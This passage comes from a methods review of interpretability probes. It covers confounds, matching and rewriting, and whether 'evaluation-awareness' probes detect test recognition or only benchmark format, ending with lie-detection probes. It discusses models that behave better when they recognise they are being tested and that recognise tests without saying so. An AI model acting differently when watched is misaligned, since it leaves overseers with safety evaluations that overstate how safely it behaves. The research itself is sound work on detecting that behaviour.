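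| Held-out split of one corpus | Both sets have the same source | Anything that drifts within the corpus |
| Matching after the fact | The researcher keeps only items that agree on measured features | Everything else, sometimes by more than before |

Suppose a researcher has 1,000 questions, half of them hard, and picks 500 at random for the model to answer with a lie. The share of hard questions will typically differ between lies and truths by about 3 percentage points. If a probe responds only to difficulty, its AUROC will be about 0.016 away from 0.5. With 40 questions, the typical difference is 16 points, and the AUROC is about 0.08 away from 0.5. She can redraw the assignment many times to see how far chance alone would move her result. If she knows which questions are hard, she can also draw 250 lies from the hard questions and 250 from the easy ones, which removes this imbalance.

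Random assignment requires control over what causes the property. Benchmark questions are memorised from the training data, so someone has to choose the questions at random before training starts, as the developers of the PIQA models did. Braun recommends that benchmark developers hold back a random portion of the questions at release, so that others can later test for contamination against an exchangeable set.

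A researcher can assign lies told on request by controlling the prompt, but this makes only the questions exchangeable. The prompts still differ in the request itself, and the activations may reflect the request instead of the lie. A researcher cannot assign spontaneous lies, only the circumstances in which they might occur.

For example, GSM1k contains 1,000 arithmetic problems commissioned to imitate those in GSM8K. Braun reports that the two sets were matched on how many people solve each problem, the number of steps and the size of the answers. Some models score up to 8 points lower on the new problems. They may have memorised the old ones, or the new ones may be harder in a way that the matching missed.

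A held-out split compares the training part of a corpus with a part kept back. This worked for the GitHub and Wikipedia texts in Braun's audits, but he cites evidence that the two sets differ in other parts of the same corpus because the documents are ordered by date. Splitting by date, as in WikiMIA, or by source guarantees a difference in topic or style, so neither gives exchangeable sets.

### Four ways to arrange the prompts

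| Technique | Example | What it balances |
|---|---|---|
| Matching | The falsehood "Lima is the capital of Chile" goes with the truth "Water boils at one hundred degrees" | Length (six words each) |
| Counterbalancing | Half the prompts end "Answer A for true, B for false" and half end "Answer A for false, B for true" | The letter that stands for "true" |
| Factorial crossing | Equal numbers of "Lie in one sentence", "Lie in one paragraph", "Tell the truth in one sentence" and "Tell the truth in one paragraph" | Length, among both lies and truths |
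| Minimal pair | "Paris is the capital of France" and "Paris is the capital of Italy" | Everything except one word |

Crossing would have solved the problem in the first lie-probe example. With 250 answers in each of the four cells, the lies average u + 0.5v and the truths 0.5v, so the difference of means is exactly u, the direction for lying. The researcher can also check whether the probe works equally well on long and short answers. For the same reason, researchers cross a prompt's purpose with its format when they study whether models notice that they are being tested.

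In a minimal pair, the word that changes is a possible confounder. With "Paris is the capital of France" and "Paris is the capital of Italy", a probe might respond to "Italy" instead of falsehood. Adding "Rome is the capital of Italy" and "Rome is the capital of France" makes every word occur equally often in true and false statements. Any weighted sum of word counts then has the same average for true and false statements. A classifier that uses pairs of words could still separate them, but only by learning which capital belongs to which country.

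### What matching does to everything else

Stuart (2010) defines matching broadly, as any method that aims to balance the distribution of measured variables between two groups. A simple version, which Braun's protocol includes as a control, sorts the items into tenths by length and discards some until both groups have the same number in each tenth.

Discarding items can unbalance features that were balanced before. Suppose the researcher has assigned lies at random, and half of the questions in each class are hard. Both lying and difficulty make answers longer:

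| | Long, hard | Long, easy | Short, hard | Short, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lies | 225 | 125 | 25 | 125 |
| Truths | 125 | 25 | 125 | 225 |

There are 350 long lies and 150 long truths, and 150 short lies and 350 short truths. If she matches on length by discarding the surplus at random, she keeps 300 lies and 300 truths. About 60% of the remaining truths answer hard questions, compared with about 40% of the remaining lies. The matching therefore lowers the AUROC of a probe that responds only to difficulty from 0.50 to 0.40.

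This happens because lying and difficulty both affect length, which makes length a common effect like the judge's flag described earlier, and matching selects on it. She could match on both length and difficulty, which in this case would also keep 300 of each. But topic, tone and anything else that affects length can become unbalanced in the same way, and she can only match on what she has measured.

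*Controlling Nuisance Variables by Using a Matched-Groups Design* (Breaugh and Arnold, 2007) builds on Meehl's criticism of matching and uses simulations to illustrate three major limitations. One is this problem, which the paper calls systematic unmatching. Another is regression toward different means, which arises when the groups come from different populations. Thorndike had already worked this out in *Regression Fallacies in the Matched Groups Experiment* (1942).

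Suppose the questions behind the lies have an average difficulty of 60 and those behind the truths 40, and the researcher matches them on difficulty ratings with a reliability of 0.8 within each group. Among questions rated 50, the best estimate of true difficulty is 60 − 0.8 × 10 = 52 for the lies and 40 + 0.8 × 10 = 48 for the truths. Matching therefore leaves an estimated gap of 4 points, a fifth of the original 20.

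The third limitation is that results from matched groups may not generalise. In the first lie-probe example, exact matching on length keeps 200 of the 1,000 answers and raises the share of short answers among the lies from 10% to 50%. If a probe catches 95% of long lies and 55% of short ones, its true detection rate is 91% in the full data and 75% in the matched data, because the two sets contain different proportions of short lies.

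Approximate matching can also introduce bias. Bräuer, in *Balanced, Yet Still Biased*, finds that the nearest available match tends to lie in a particular direction, depending on how the data are spread around each item. If short answers far outnumber long ones, for instance, the closest match for a 100-token lie will more often be shorter than longer. The usual balance checks generally miss this bias. *Treating Matching as a Variable in a Sociological Experiment* recommends recording the quality of each match and using it in the analysis, since ignoring differences in quality can lead to serious errors.

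A researcher can also keep a confounder constant by using only items with one value of it, but this reduces both the amount of data and the generality of the results. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, did this to the training data of models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. The full set had 392,702 training pairs. Only 69,652 remained when both sentences had to be in the past tense, and 43,178 when both had to have a singular object. Even then the tense was not perfectly constant, because the automatic tense labels matched the benchmark's only 89% of the time.

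Tense could hardly have helped the models trained only on past-tense pairs, but a probe still recovered it from their activations. For the simplest model, the probe's accuracy was 82.2%, compared with 82.4% when the model was trained on an equally large set with mixed tenses. The word embeddings were a likely source, since the models started from vectors pretrained on other text. In a further comparison on the full data, the probe's accuracy fell from 84% to 60% when the simplest model started from random vectors instead. So keeping a property constant in one stage of training does not keep it out of the activations.

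### Concepts that cannot change alone

Most concepts do not have minimal pairs as neat as the one about Paris, because removing one unwanted difference introduces another. To make "Send me the file" polite, a writer might change it to "Could you please send me the file?" The request is now a question, contains "please" and has seven words instead of four. Lengthening the blunt version to "Send me the file by noon today" equalises the word counts but adds a deadline.

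Varying the repairs partly helps. If some polite requests are short and some blunt ones long, and if "please" also occurs in blunt requests ("Please just send it already"), no single feature identifies politeness. But a request cannot become more polite without a change in its words or punctuation, so the researcher must decide which changes are part of politeness and which are confounds. The same choice arises about detail when defining a lie.

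### Rewriting once and rewriting twice

Writing such pairs by hand takes time, so researchers often ask a language model to change one attribute of a text and leave the rest alone. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) studies what goes wrong when the rewriter also changes other things. The researchers wanted to know how attributes such as sentiment affect a reward model, which scores responses and helps train other language models.

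In one experiment, researchers added typos to film reviews, but only to those that began with a vowel. They then asked GPT-4o to change whether a review began with a vowel, which should not affect its score. GPT-4o also corrected the typos without being asked. One review scored −7.6 before the rewrite and −5.6 after it, so beginning with a vowel seemed to lower the score by two points.

Reber and colleagues solve this by rewriting the text a second time, back to its original value of the attribute, and comparing the two rewrites. The second rewrite of this review began with a vowel again, still had no typos and scored −5.6. The estimated effect is therefore −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0.

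In general, let a text's score be g(W) + q, where W is 1 if the text has the attribute and 0 if it does not, and q is the contribution of everything the rewriter may disturb. For a text that starts with W = 1, the two comparisons are

one rewrite: g(1) − g(0) + (q_original − q_once)
two rewrites: g(1) − g(0) + (q_twice − q_once)

The bracket in the second line averages to zero under two assumptions:

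- The disturbed features follow the same distribution after every rewrite, whichever way the rewriter changed the attribute.
- These features add to the score separately, so a typo costs the same in a positive review as in a negative one.

Reber and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased under certain assumptions. They describe these assumptions as sufficient conditions and say the proof shows only that the method can work.

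The correction also depends on how thoroughly the first rewrite removes the original features. Suppose the typos lower the score by two points and each rewrite corrects only half of the remaining typos. The single comparison is then off by −2 − (−1) = −1, and the double comparison by −0.5 − (−1) = +0.5, a smaller error in the opposite direction.

Politeness violates the first assumption more seriously. A rewriter usually lengthens a text when making it polite and shortens it when making it blunt. Rewriting twice cancels changes that the rewriter makes in both directions, such as fixing typos, but not side effects of the change in politeness itself, so it removes none of the effect of length.

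The wording of the rewriter's instruction matters for the same reason. Reber and colleagues point out that "more helpful" and "more helpful, providing additional relevant information" define different attributes, and the second practically requires a longer text.

They tested the method by deliberately creating confounding. They sorted film reviews into long positive, short positive, long negative and short negative ones, then drew samples of 9,374 reviews with increasingly strong correlations between length and positive sentiment. They replaced the reward model with a sentiment classifier, because a review's length should hardly affect the classifier's output. The plain difference in output between long and short reviews grew with the correlation. The estimate from a single rewrite stayed near zero but drifted downwards, while the estimate from two rewrites did not change.

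On real reward models, the plain comparison gave much larger effects of length, complexity and helpfulness than double rewriting did, and a smaller effect of sentiment. Reber and colleagues suggest that reward models' apparent preference for long answers may be mostly an artefact of the plain comparison. That conclusion depends on whether the rewriter can change length without also changing other properties, such as the amount of information.

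The method was built for reward models and tested only on models that give a text a single score. A probe also does this, so a researcher could use the probe's score in place of the reward. She would have to assume that the effects of typos, tone and the target property add up separately in the activations, which she could partly test by repeating the experiment with increasing correlation.

Even without the formula, the method suggests using rewrites for both classes in a probe's training data. If all the polite texts are originals and all the blunt ones are rewrites, the probe can separate them by the rewriter's style instead of by politeness.

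### A factorial comparison inside a model

Serbian is written in both Latin and Cyrillic, and a simple program can convert text from one alphabet to the other without loss. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, used this to change a sentence's script while keeping its language, wording and meaning fixed. The dataset has 300 sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian. Each version has a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence in the same language and script whose length differs by at most three words, making 3,600 texts in total.

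Karne ran the texts through Gemma 3 27B and recorded which features of a sparse autoencoder were active at the last token. The overlap between two texts is the number of features active in both, divided by the number active in at least one. The table gives the average over all layers.

| Texts compared | What differs | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Serbian in Cyrillic and in Latin script | Script | 0.73 |
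| English original and English paraphrase | Wording | 0.63 |
| Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | Language | 0.50 |
| English original and Russian paraphrase | Script, language and wording | 0.39 |
| English original and unrelated Russian sentence | All of these and meaning | 0.13 |

Karne concludes from the last two rows that the features encode meaning across languages. The gap between 0.39 and 0.13 is good evidence that something in the content survives translation, and neither script nor length can explain the gap. The features could still encode something narrower than the meaning of the whole sentence, since a sentence and its translation also share their topic, names and numbers.

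The design's four factors do not all vary independently. Translation changes the words along with the language, so no comparison varies language alone. Script varies alone only in Serbian, which Karne chose because people use both of its scripts. A full crossing would need English in Cyrillic, but hardly anyone writes English that way, so the text would be unfamiliar to the model as well as in a different script.

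Even changing the script has a side effect, because the model splits Latin and Cyrillic text into different numbers of tokens. Karne found almost no correlation between this difference in token count and the overlap, so the difference is unlikely to explain the overlap.

The study mainly tested the short descriptions that language models write for such features. If a feature's description names a topic, the feature should be active whenever a text is about that topic. Karne selected features that were active on both the English original and the Russian paraphrase, then tested them on other versions of the same sentence. The features were inactive on the Serbian versions up to four times as often as on the English paraphrase, and on Cyrillic script up to 1.35 times as often as on Latin script.

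The comparison between Serbian and English is partly unfair because Karne chose features that responded to the English original, and an English paraphrase shares many of its words. Karne therefore treats the gap between Serbian and English as an upper bound. The comparison between the two Serbian scripts does not have this problem, since neither Serbian version was used to select the features. If anything, choosing features that respond to Russian should have favoured Cyrillic.

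The study also shows that model-written texts need checking. Claude wrote the English paraphrases and translated them, and two native speakers per language judged their meaning and naturalness. They accepted 96% of the English paraphrases and 91% of the Russian ones unchanged, but only 71% of the Serbian ones. Most corrections changed one to three words, and Karne found no robust difference in results between corrected and uncorrected paraphrases.

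### Two checks on a design

Before recording any activations, a researcher can train a blind classifier, which sees the texts but not the model under study. If the target property is absent from the text, as with contamination, the classifier should do no better than chance. Braun's nuisance baseline serves this purpose, and he drew no conclusion from WikiMIA because the baseline scored high on it. He suggests the same test for GSM8K and GSM1k. If the classifier can tell them apart, its weights will also show which features the writers failed to match.

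When the text itself carries the target property, as with polite and blunt requests, a blind classifier should succeed, and its success does not count against the design. The researcher can instead give the classifier only what should not differ between the classes, such as the questions without the instruction to lie, or the length and topic of each request.

How informative a result near 0.5 is depends on the classifier and the sample size. With 100 test items, the standard error of the accuracy is 5 percentage points, so a classifier with a true accuracy of 0.55 would often be hard to distinguish from chance. A weak classifier, like any surface baseline, can also miss a real difference.

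The other check looks for faults in the analysis. The researcher splits one of her sets into two random halves and runs the whole procedure as if one half had the target property. Since the halves differ only by chance, about one split in twenty should give p < 0.05. Braun's protocol repeats this twenty times and tests whether the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If small values are too common, the procedure is producing false findings.

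Random halves have nearly the same length, difficulty and topic, so this check cannot reveal a confounder. It also misses faults that appear only when a confounder differs between the sets. In the earlier example with 50 long lies and 50 short truths, residualising on the full data gave an AUROC of 0.08 on pure noise. With random halves, the same faulty procedure would give about 0.5 and pass. Splitting a set by length would expose the fault, because the halves would differ in length, as the sets do in the real comparison.

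## Does an evaluation-awareness probe read the test or its format?

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to distinguish test prompts from those of ordinary use, which researchers call deployment. If models behave better when they recognise a test, safety tests will overstate how safely they behave in deployment. Researchers can measure this ability by asking the model. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), for example, follows a transcript with closed questions about whether it comes from evaluation or deployment. But most of these questions mention evaluation, which may influence the answer. A probe avoids this problem because it needs only the model's activations.

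### The claim and its confound

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) claim in *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* that Llama 3.3 70B represents the difference between tests and deployment. They built their main direction from simple yes-or-no questions about being in a test, by subtracting the activations for one answer from those for the other. They scored it on 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), half from tests and half from deployment. Its AUROC was 0.816, compared with 0.584 for prompt length, 0.598 for the number of special characters and 0.517 for random directions. They conclude that the direction captures evaluation awareness and not spurious correlations.

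Those baselines are weak because length and special characters are only two of the differences between the prompts. The test prompts in this set are synthetic multiple-choice questions, and the deployment prompts are real user requests. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) trained a classifier on counts of individual words in the same set, which reached an AUROC of 0.993 on held-out prompts. The classifier associated words such as "choices" with tests, and "write" and "me" with deployment. This result shows that any direction correlated with format can score well here. It does not show that word counts beat the probe, because the classifier learned from the set's labels and the probe's direction did not.

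In most datasets of test and deployment prompts, format correlates with the label. Benchmarks need answers that a program can mark, so they use multiple-choice questions or problems with a fixed answer template. Chatbot users write in whatever format they like. Researchers who take test prompts from benchmarks and deployment prompts from chat logs therefore get two sets that differ in format as well as purpose. Nguyen and colleagues noticed in their own results that prompts the probe classified as tests often had more structure, and that it rated mathematics questions from real users as test-like.

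Whether format is a confounder depends on what the probe is meant to detect. If it is meant to detect whether a prompt comes from a test, format is a mediator, because the prompt's origin can affect the model's activations only through its text. If it is meant to detect the model's judgement that it is being tested, format is a confounder, because format can influence that judgement and also affect the activations directly. In that case the labels should record the model's judgement, but most studies label prompts by their source.

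### Devbunova's crossed design

*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) varied the purpose and format of prompts independently. The probes were logistic regressions on Llama 3.1 8B's activations at the last token. The table gives the share of each kind of prompt that two probes at layer 24 classified as evaluation.

| Purpose and format | Source | Standard probe | Paired probe |
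|---|---|---|---|
| Test, benchmark format | Three benchmarks: MMLU, ARC and GSM8K | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Test, free-form | First turns of dialogues from MuTual | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Deployment, free-form | First user messages from ShareGPT, a collection of chat logs | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Deployment, benchmark format | ShareGPT messages rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe was trained only on benchmark tests and free-form deployment prompts, the usual contrast in this research. The paired probe was trained on all four kinds of prompt, so format no longer predicted the label.

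Devbunova also controlled for prompt length and for answers included in the rewritten prompts. The benchmark prompts had a median length of 248 characters, compared with 113 for the ShareGPT messages. She sorted the benchmark prompts into 30 bins by length and drew the same number of ShareGPT messages for each bin, which left 1,076 prompts of each kind. The language model that rewrote the ShareGPT messages sometimes filled in the answer too. Before she removed these answers, the standard probe classified 55% to 70% of the rewritten prompts as evaluation. Afterwards it classified 94% to 95% of them that way, so the answers had hidden part of the effect of format.

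She also rewrote the deployment prompts in an academic tone without changing their structure. The standard probe classified almost none of the rewritten prompts as evaluation, so it responds to the template and not to formal language. The results at other layers were nearly identical. For this model, these findings are strong evidence that the usual contrast produces a probe for benchmark format.

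The 94.5% may not all be errors. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar et al., 2026) used Devbunova's prompts to test models' own classifications instead of probes. Across 32 runs, the best AUROC was 0.622. Llama 3.1 8B, the model Devbunova had probed, scored 0.491. It correctly classified more than 90% of the tests in benchmark format but almost none of the deployment prompts in that format, which is the same mistake the standard probe made. The probe may therefore be wrong about where the prompts came from but still match the model's own classification of them. The data cannot show whether the probe detects that classification, because a probe that responded only to format would produce the same result.

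### Source still predicts purpose

The paired probe may have succeeded by recognising the sources of the prompts, an explanation Devbunova did not test. All the deployment prompts come from ShareGPT, directly or after rewriting, and none of the test prompts do, so a probe that recognised the sources could classify every prompt correctly without any information about testing. The probe's success therefore doesn't establish that the model represents purpose separately from format, although Nayan and colleagues describe it as a genuine context signal.

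It could do this by topic, since ShareGPT users probably ask about different topics from those in school exams. It could also use style, because a language model wrote all the deployment prompts in benchmark format and none of the tests. Length could also help with the free-form prompts, because the matching covered only the standard probe's two training sets and the MuTual turns are shorter.

The MuTual result makes this explanation more plausible. Cui, Wu and colleagues (2020) built *MuTual*, a test of reasoning about whole dialogues, from English listening exams for Chinese students. Devbunova used only the first turn of each dialogue, which she describes as an approximation. That turn is typically a line of everyday conversation with no question attached. A model would have little reason to regard such a line as a test, yet the paired probe classified 100% of these lines as evaluation.

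Devbunova also applied both probes to 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, two sets of harmful requests for testing safety. Neither probe classified any of them as evaluation. If the paired probe had learned a general representation of being tested, it should have classified at least some of them as evaluation, unless the model does not represent these requests as tests. A better check would be to train on prompts from some sources and test on prompts from others. The prompts would include free-form tests that a person could recognise as tests, and both classes would include rewritten prompts.

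### The same task under 36 pairs of framings

If two prompts contain the same task, the task's source cannot explain a difference between them. Noël wrote six introductions that announce an evaluation (evaluation framings) and six that describe ordinary use (deployment framings), and placed them before byte-identical task texts. One evaluation framing tells the model that supervisors are watching the session, and one deployment framing describes an agent in the middle of a job for a user. Each pairing of an evaluation framing with a deployment framing gives one difference-of-means direction, for a total of 36 directions per model.

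Noël scored every direction on the 400 SAD prompts. The score is the distance of the AUROC from 0.5 at the layer where that distance is largest, so an AUROC of 0.7 and one of 0.3 both score 0.2. The table gives the scores for four sizes of Qwen2.5 when the supervision framing is paired with each of three deployment framings. The last column is the correlation between the score and the logarithm of the model's size.

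| Deployment framing | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent in the middle of a job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| Service that answers an app's requests | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| Private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher would conclude from the first framing that larger models are more aware of being tested, and from the last that they are less aware. Of the 36 pairs, 21 gave a positive correlation and 15 a negative one.

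Correlations across four models vary widely by chance, so the change of sign is weak evidence by itself. Noël therefore split the scoring prompts into random halves and estimated each pair's trend on each half. The trends from the two halves correlated at 0.78, so they depend mostly on the framings and not on which prompts were in the set, though they still describe only four models. Reruns on six sizes of Qwen3 and four of OLMo-2 also produced both signs, but positive correlations were more common there, at 67% and 83% of pairs respectively.

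Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, report that evaluation awareness increases with size across 15 models from 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, finds no such pattern among 11 models. In the Gemma 2 family, the AUROC fell from 0.756 at 2 billion parameters to 0.586 at 27 billion. Noël argues that the choice of prompt can explain the disagreement, because both trends fall within the range that his 36 pairs produce. But the studies also used different models, so this does not establish that the prompts caused the disagreement.

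The directions also depend on the framing. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. Directions from the same pair of framings but different tasks had a cosine of 0.9995. Directions from different pairs of framings averaged 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. Noël attributes 27% of the variance in the directions to a component that all pairs share, 40% to the evaluation framing and 32% to the deployment framing. The average of 0.37 includes pairs that share one framing, and by this breakdown the cosine for pairs that share neither should be about 0.27.

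That is still far above the cosine between two random directions in a space of this size, which would be close to 0, so the framings do have something in common. It could be a representation of being tested, or something narrower, such as the mention of supervisors and graders.

### How much of the score belongs to the model

Noël's most general result comes from a decomposition of variance, which asks how much of the variation in a set of scores goes with each choice in the design. Suppose two models have these scores:

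| | Framing 1 | Framing 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Model B | 0.10 | 0.20 |

Both models average 0.15, and so do both framings. All the variation is an interaction, meaning the effect of the framing depends on the model. A researcher who used only framing 1 would rank model A first, but using only framing 2 would reverse the ranking. If model A had scored 0.20 under both framings and model B 0.10, all the variation would come from the difference between models, and either framing would give the right ranking.

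In the Qwen2.5 data, differences between the models accounted for 0.8% of the variance. To work out whether more data would help, Noël used generalizability theory, which psychologists developed for measurements that depend on the choice of questions or raters. Its main coefficient estimates how reliably a design ranks the models:

Eρ²(k, n) = σ²_m / (σ²_m + σ²_mf/k + σ²_mi/n + σ²_res/(kn))

σ²_m is the variance between models, σ²_mf the interaction between models and framings, σ²_mi the interaction between models and test items, and σ²_res the remaining variance. The design uses k pairs of framings and n blocks of items. The formula omits any framing effect that raises every model's score equally, because it leaves the ranking unchanged. A coefficient of 1 means that new framings and items would give the same ranking, and 0 means that the ranking carries no information about the models.

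With one pair of framings, the usual practice, the coefficient was 0.018. Unlimited items would raise it only to 0.021, because adding items does not reduce the σ²_mf term in the denominator, which is the variance from the interaction between model and framing. This limit implies that σ²_mf is about 47 times as large as the variance between models. Unlimited framings with the same items would raise the coefficient to 0.541.

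Therefore, no number of framings would reach the conventional standard of 0.80 for these models. Noël estimates that about 9 pairs would be enough if models differ as much as published scores suggest, and 10 given the variances he measured in OLMo-2. The requirement rises to 56 evaluation framings if the analysis treats evaluation and deployment framings as separate choices.

The figure of 0.8% does not hold across model families. The corresponding figure was 3.2% for Qwen3 and 13.1% for OLMo-2, and each estimate comes from only four to six models. The estimates also depend on how varied the framings are, and Noël wrote his to differ from one another. In all three families, though, the interaction with framing was larger than the variance between models.

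Like the wording, the scoring procedure involved hidden choices. Noël wrote 12 versions of it, all consistent with the published descriptions, which differed in details such as which layers they searched and how they treated line breaks. When he added these versions to the analysis, they accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other component.

### A direction without content

A score of 0.2 would be impressive if meaningless directions scored 0. Noël estimated what they do score by applying Hewitt and Liang's idea of a control task to directions. Manek's directions are averages of differences between paired activations a_i and b_i. Noël gave each difference a random sign:

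d = (1/n) Σ s_i (a_i − b_i), where each s_i is +1 or −1 with equal probability

This keeps the prompts, the model and the scoring procedure but removes any consistent difference between the two sides of a pair, so the resulting direction should carry no information about evaluation.

These content-free directions reached 70% to 116% of the published scores. Noël made eight comparisons, testing four Qwen2.5 models under each of two prompt layouts. Both layouts are in Manek's code, which does not record which one produced the published scores. For the 7B model, the published score was 0.190, while content-free directions averaged 0.220 under one layout and 0.203 under the other. No model beat its control by at least two standard deviations under both layouts, though one did so under the first and two others did so under the second.

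Meaningless directions score this well for two reasons. First, the two classes of SAD prompts differ in so many ways that an arbitrary direction usually separates them a little. Second, the score is the best result across 24 to 36 layers, and separation counts as a success regardless of which class scores higher.

The usual control with random directions can miss this. If a random direction gives an AUROC of 0.7, the opposite direction gives 0.3 and is equally likely, so the average is 0.5 however different the two classes are. Nguyen and colleagues' 0.517 for random directions fits this pattern. A fair control would select the best layer for each random direction, as for the real one, and report the spread of the results.

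The control shows that the scores of Manek's directions on this set are weak evidence that they contain information about evaluation, though they may still contain some. Noël also tried to correct Chaudhary and colleagues' result, but could adjust only for the choice of the best layer. Their correlation with model size fell from 0.60 to 0.56, so the trend remained after this adjustment. Testing the trend against content-free directions would require rerunning models of up to 70 billion parameters.

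### The case for matched pairs

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, make the best case that a simple direction can avoid the format problem. They used 16 pairs of prompts from an earlier study by Hua, Qin and colleagues. The prompts in each pair have the same style, length and topic, but one says the model is talking to a real user and the other says it is talking to an AI evaluator. They computed the mean difference in activations between the two versions and tested the resulting direction on other data. In six models of 7 to 49 billion parameters, this direction separated prompts from MASK, an honesty benchmark, from real user prompts with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer.

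This method has an advantage over Devbunova's standard probe because both prompts in a pair have the same format, so the direction cannot have picked up multiple-choice templates from its training data. Heidari and colleagues argue that surface features are therefore unlikely to dominate it. They also found that adding the direction to a model's activations made some models more likely to mention being tested, which suggests that the direction has some connection with the concept.

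However, matching the training pairs does not match the test prompts, and Heidari and colleagues acknowledge that their test prompts differ in topic, style and length. A probe can respond to format even if it did not learn to do so from the training data. Suppose natural prompts activate no representation of being tested, but benchmark prompts lie 10 units further than user prompts along a format direction. If the cosine between that direction and the probe's direction is 0.1, the mean probe scores of the two classes differ by 1 unit. With a standard deviation of 1 unit in each class, the AUROC is 0.76.

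One of their results points to such a problem. When they averaged the probe's score over all tokens in Nemotron 49B, the middle layers separated the two classes with the opposite sign on MASK than on two other benchmarks. A measure of being tested should have the same sign on every benchmark.

In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) tested the same 16-pair method with better labels. They trained a 27-billion-parameter model to add a section sign (§) to its answer whenever it takes a prompt to be an evaluation. This let them label each prompt by the model's apparent judgement instead of its source, and so compare prompts within a single dataset, where the source is constant.

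| Dataset | AUROC of the 16-pair direction |
|---|---|
| WildChat (real user prompts) | 0.477 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.494 |
| Triggers | 0.443 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.931 |

The direction predicted the label at close to chance on three of the four datasets. The exception is BBH, where every prompt begins with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicts the label with an AUROC of 0.973. Adding the direction to the activations still changed the model's behaviour, raising the share of HarmBench answers with the sign from 5% to 41%. A direction can therefore influence whether a model treats a prompt as a test even if it doesn't identify which prompts the model already treats that way.

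The study also shows why format is hard to remove. The model added the sign to 99.7% of its answers to MMLU's multiple-choice questions, but to few of its answers to harmful requests. When the system prompt said that the interaction was not an evaluation, the share on MMLU fell to 0.1%, although the questions had the same format. In this model, format is evidence for a judgement that other information can overrule. (The researchers had trained the model to link the sign with evaluation, so an ordinary model might not keep the two apart so clearly.)

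### What remains possible

A high AUROC on benchmark prompts and chat logs does not show that a probe detects evaluation awareness, because differences in format alone can produce the same score. Researchers also cannot rank models like those in Noël's study by their scores under a single pair of framings. His results make it unlikely that any one pair yields *the* direction for evaluation awareness, since most of each direction is specific to the wording of its pair.

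None of this shows that models lack a representation of being tested. The component that Noël's 36 directions share could be part of one. Donnelly and colleagues also got more encouraging results from a probe trained on reasoning in which the original model mentioned being tested. It predicted the section sign on WildChat with an AUROC of 0.794, and it could not have relied on source, which was constant there. But some WildChat prompts may look more like exam questions than others, and the probe was near chance on EvalAwareBench and Triggers.

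The size of the models also limits what the negative results can show. Devbunova studied one model of 8 billion parameters, and Noël's main analysis covers models of 0.5 to 7 billion, with reruns up to 32 billion. Nayan and colleagues found that models of 2 billion parameters or fewer could barely distinguish tests from deployment when asked. Two of Noël's four main models are in that range, so those two may have had little awareness to measure and little difference between them to find.

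Much larger models can be better at recognising tests. Donnelly and colleagues cite tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6, when asked afterwards, identified 45.5% of evaluations, compared with 12.5% for its predecessor. It mentioned being tested without being asked in only 2.3% of cases, down from its predecessor's 11.0%. A reliable probe would be most useful for models like this one, which can recognise a test but rarely mention it, and neither Devbunova nor Noël studied such a model.

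## What if the confound and the property never come apart? The case of lie detection

Devbunova could separate a prompt's purpose from its format by rewriting chat messages as benchmark questions. Lie detection often has no such cases. Language models seldom lie without a reason, so researchers usually tell them to, and an obedient model then lies when told to and at no other time. Suppose a researcher collects 1,000 answers from such a model:

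| | Told to be honest | Told to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful answer | 500 | 0 |
| Lie | 0 | 500 |

"Told to lie" and "lied" take the same value for every answer, so they are perfectly aliased, and we cannot tell from these answers which of the two a probe detects. Let T be 1 for a lie and I be 1 for an instruction to lie, and suppose a probe's score is s = βT + γI. Because T = I, s = (β + γ)T, so the data determine only the sum of β and γ. A probe that responds only to lying (β = 1, γ = 0) gives the same scores as one that responds only to the instruction (β = 0, γ = 1).

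Adjusting for the instruction does not help because no lie has the same instruction as a truth, so there is nothing to compare. The same problem arises when every lie is long and every truth short. Residualising the lie label on the instruction leaves 0 for every answer. A more powerful probe would not help either, because its labels would be the same whichever property the researcher had in mind. Another 10,000 answers from the same procedure would contain only the same two combinations of instruction and label, as would any held-out test set.

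### When a few answers carry the whole estimate

If the model occasionally disobeys, the two labels are nearly aliased. The researcher can then estimate β and γ separately, but only the answers on which the labels disagree tell her anything about the difference. In a regression of the score on both labels, the variance of the estimate of β is

Var(β̂) = σ² / (n · Var(T) · (1 − R²))

where σ² is the variance of the noise, n the number of answers, and R² the share of the lie label's variance that the instruction predicts. If half the answers are lies and half the instructions are to lie, R² = (2g − 1)², where g is the rate at which the two labels agree. As g approaches 1, so does R², and the variance grows without limit.

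*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) proposes a minimum sample size for such cases. An analysis that needs at least n_min answers on which the labels disagree needs N ≥ n_min/(1 − g) answers in total. The last column below uses n_min = 25.

| Agreement between the labels | Informative answers per 1,000 | Standard error, relative to unrelated labels | Answers needed for 25 informative ones |
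|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 250 | 1.2 times | 100 |
| 90% | 100 | 1.7 times | 250 |
| 95% | 50 | 2.3 times | 500 |
| 99% | 10 | 5.0 times | 2,500 |
| 100% | 0 | no estimate | none suffices |

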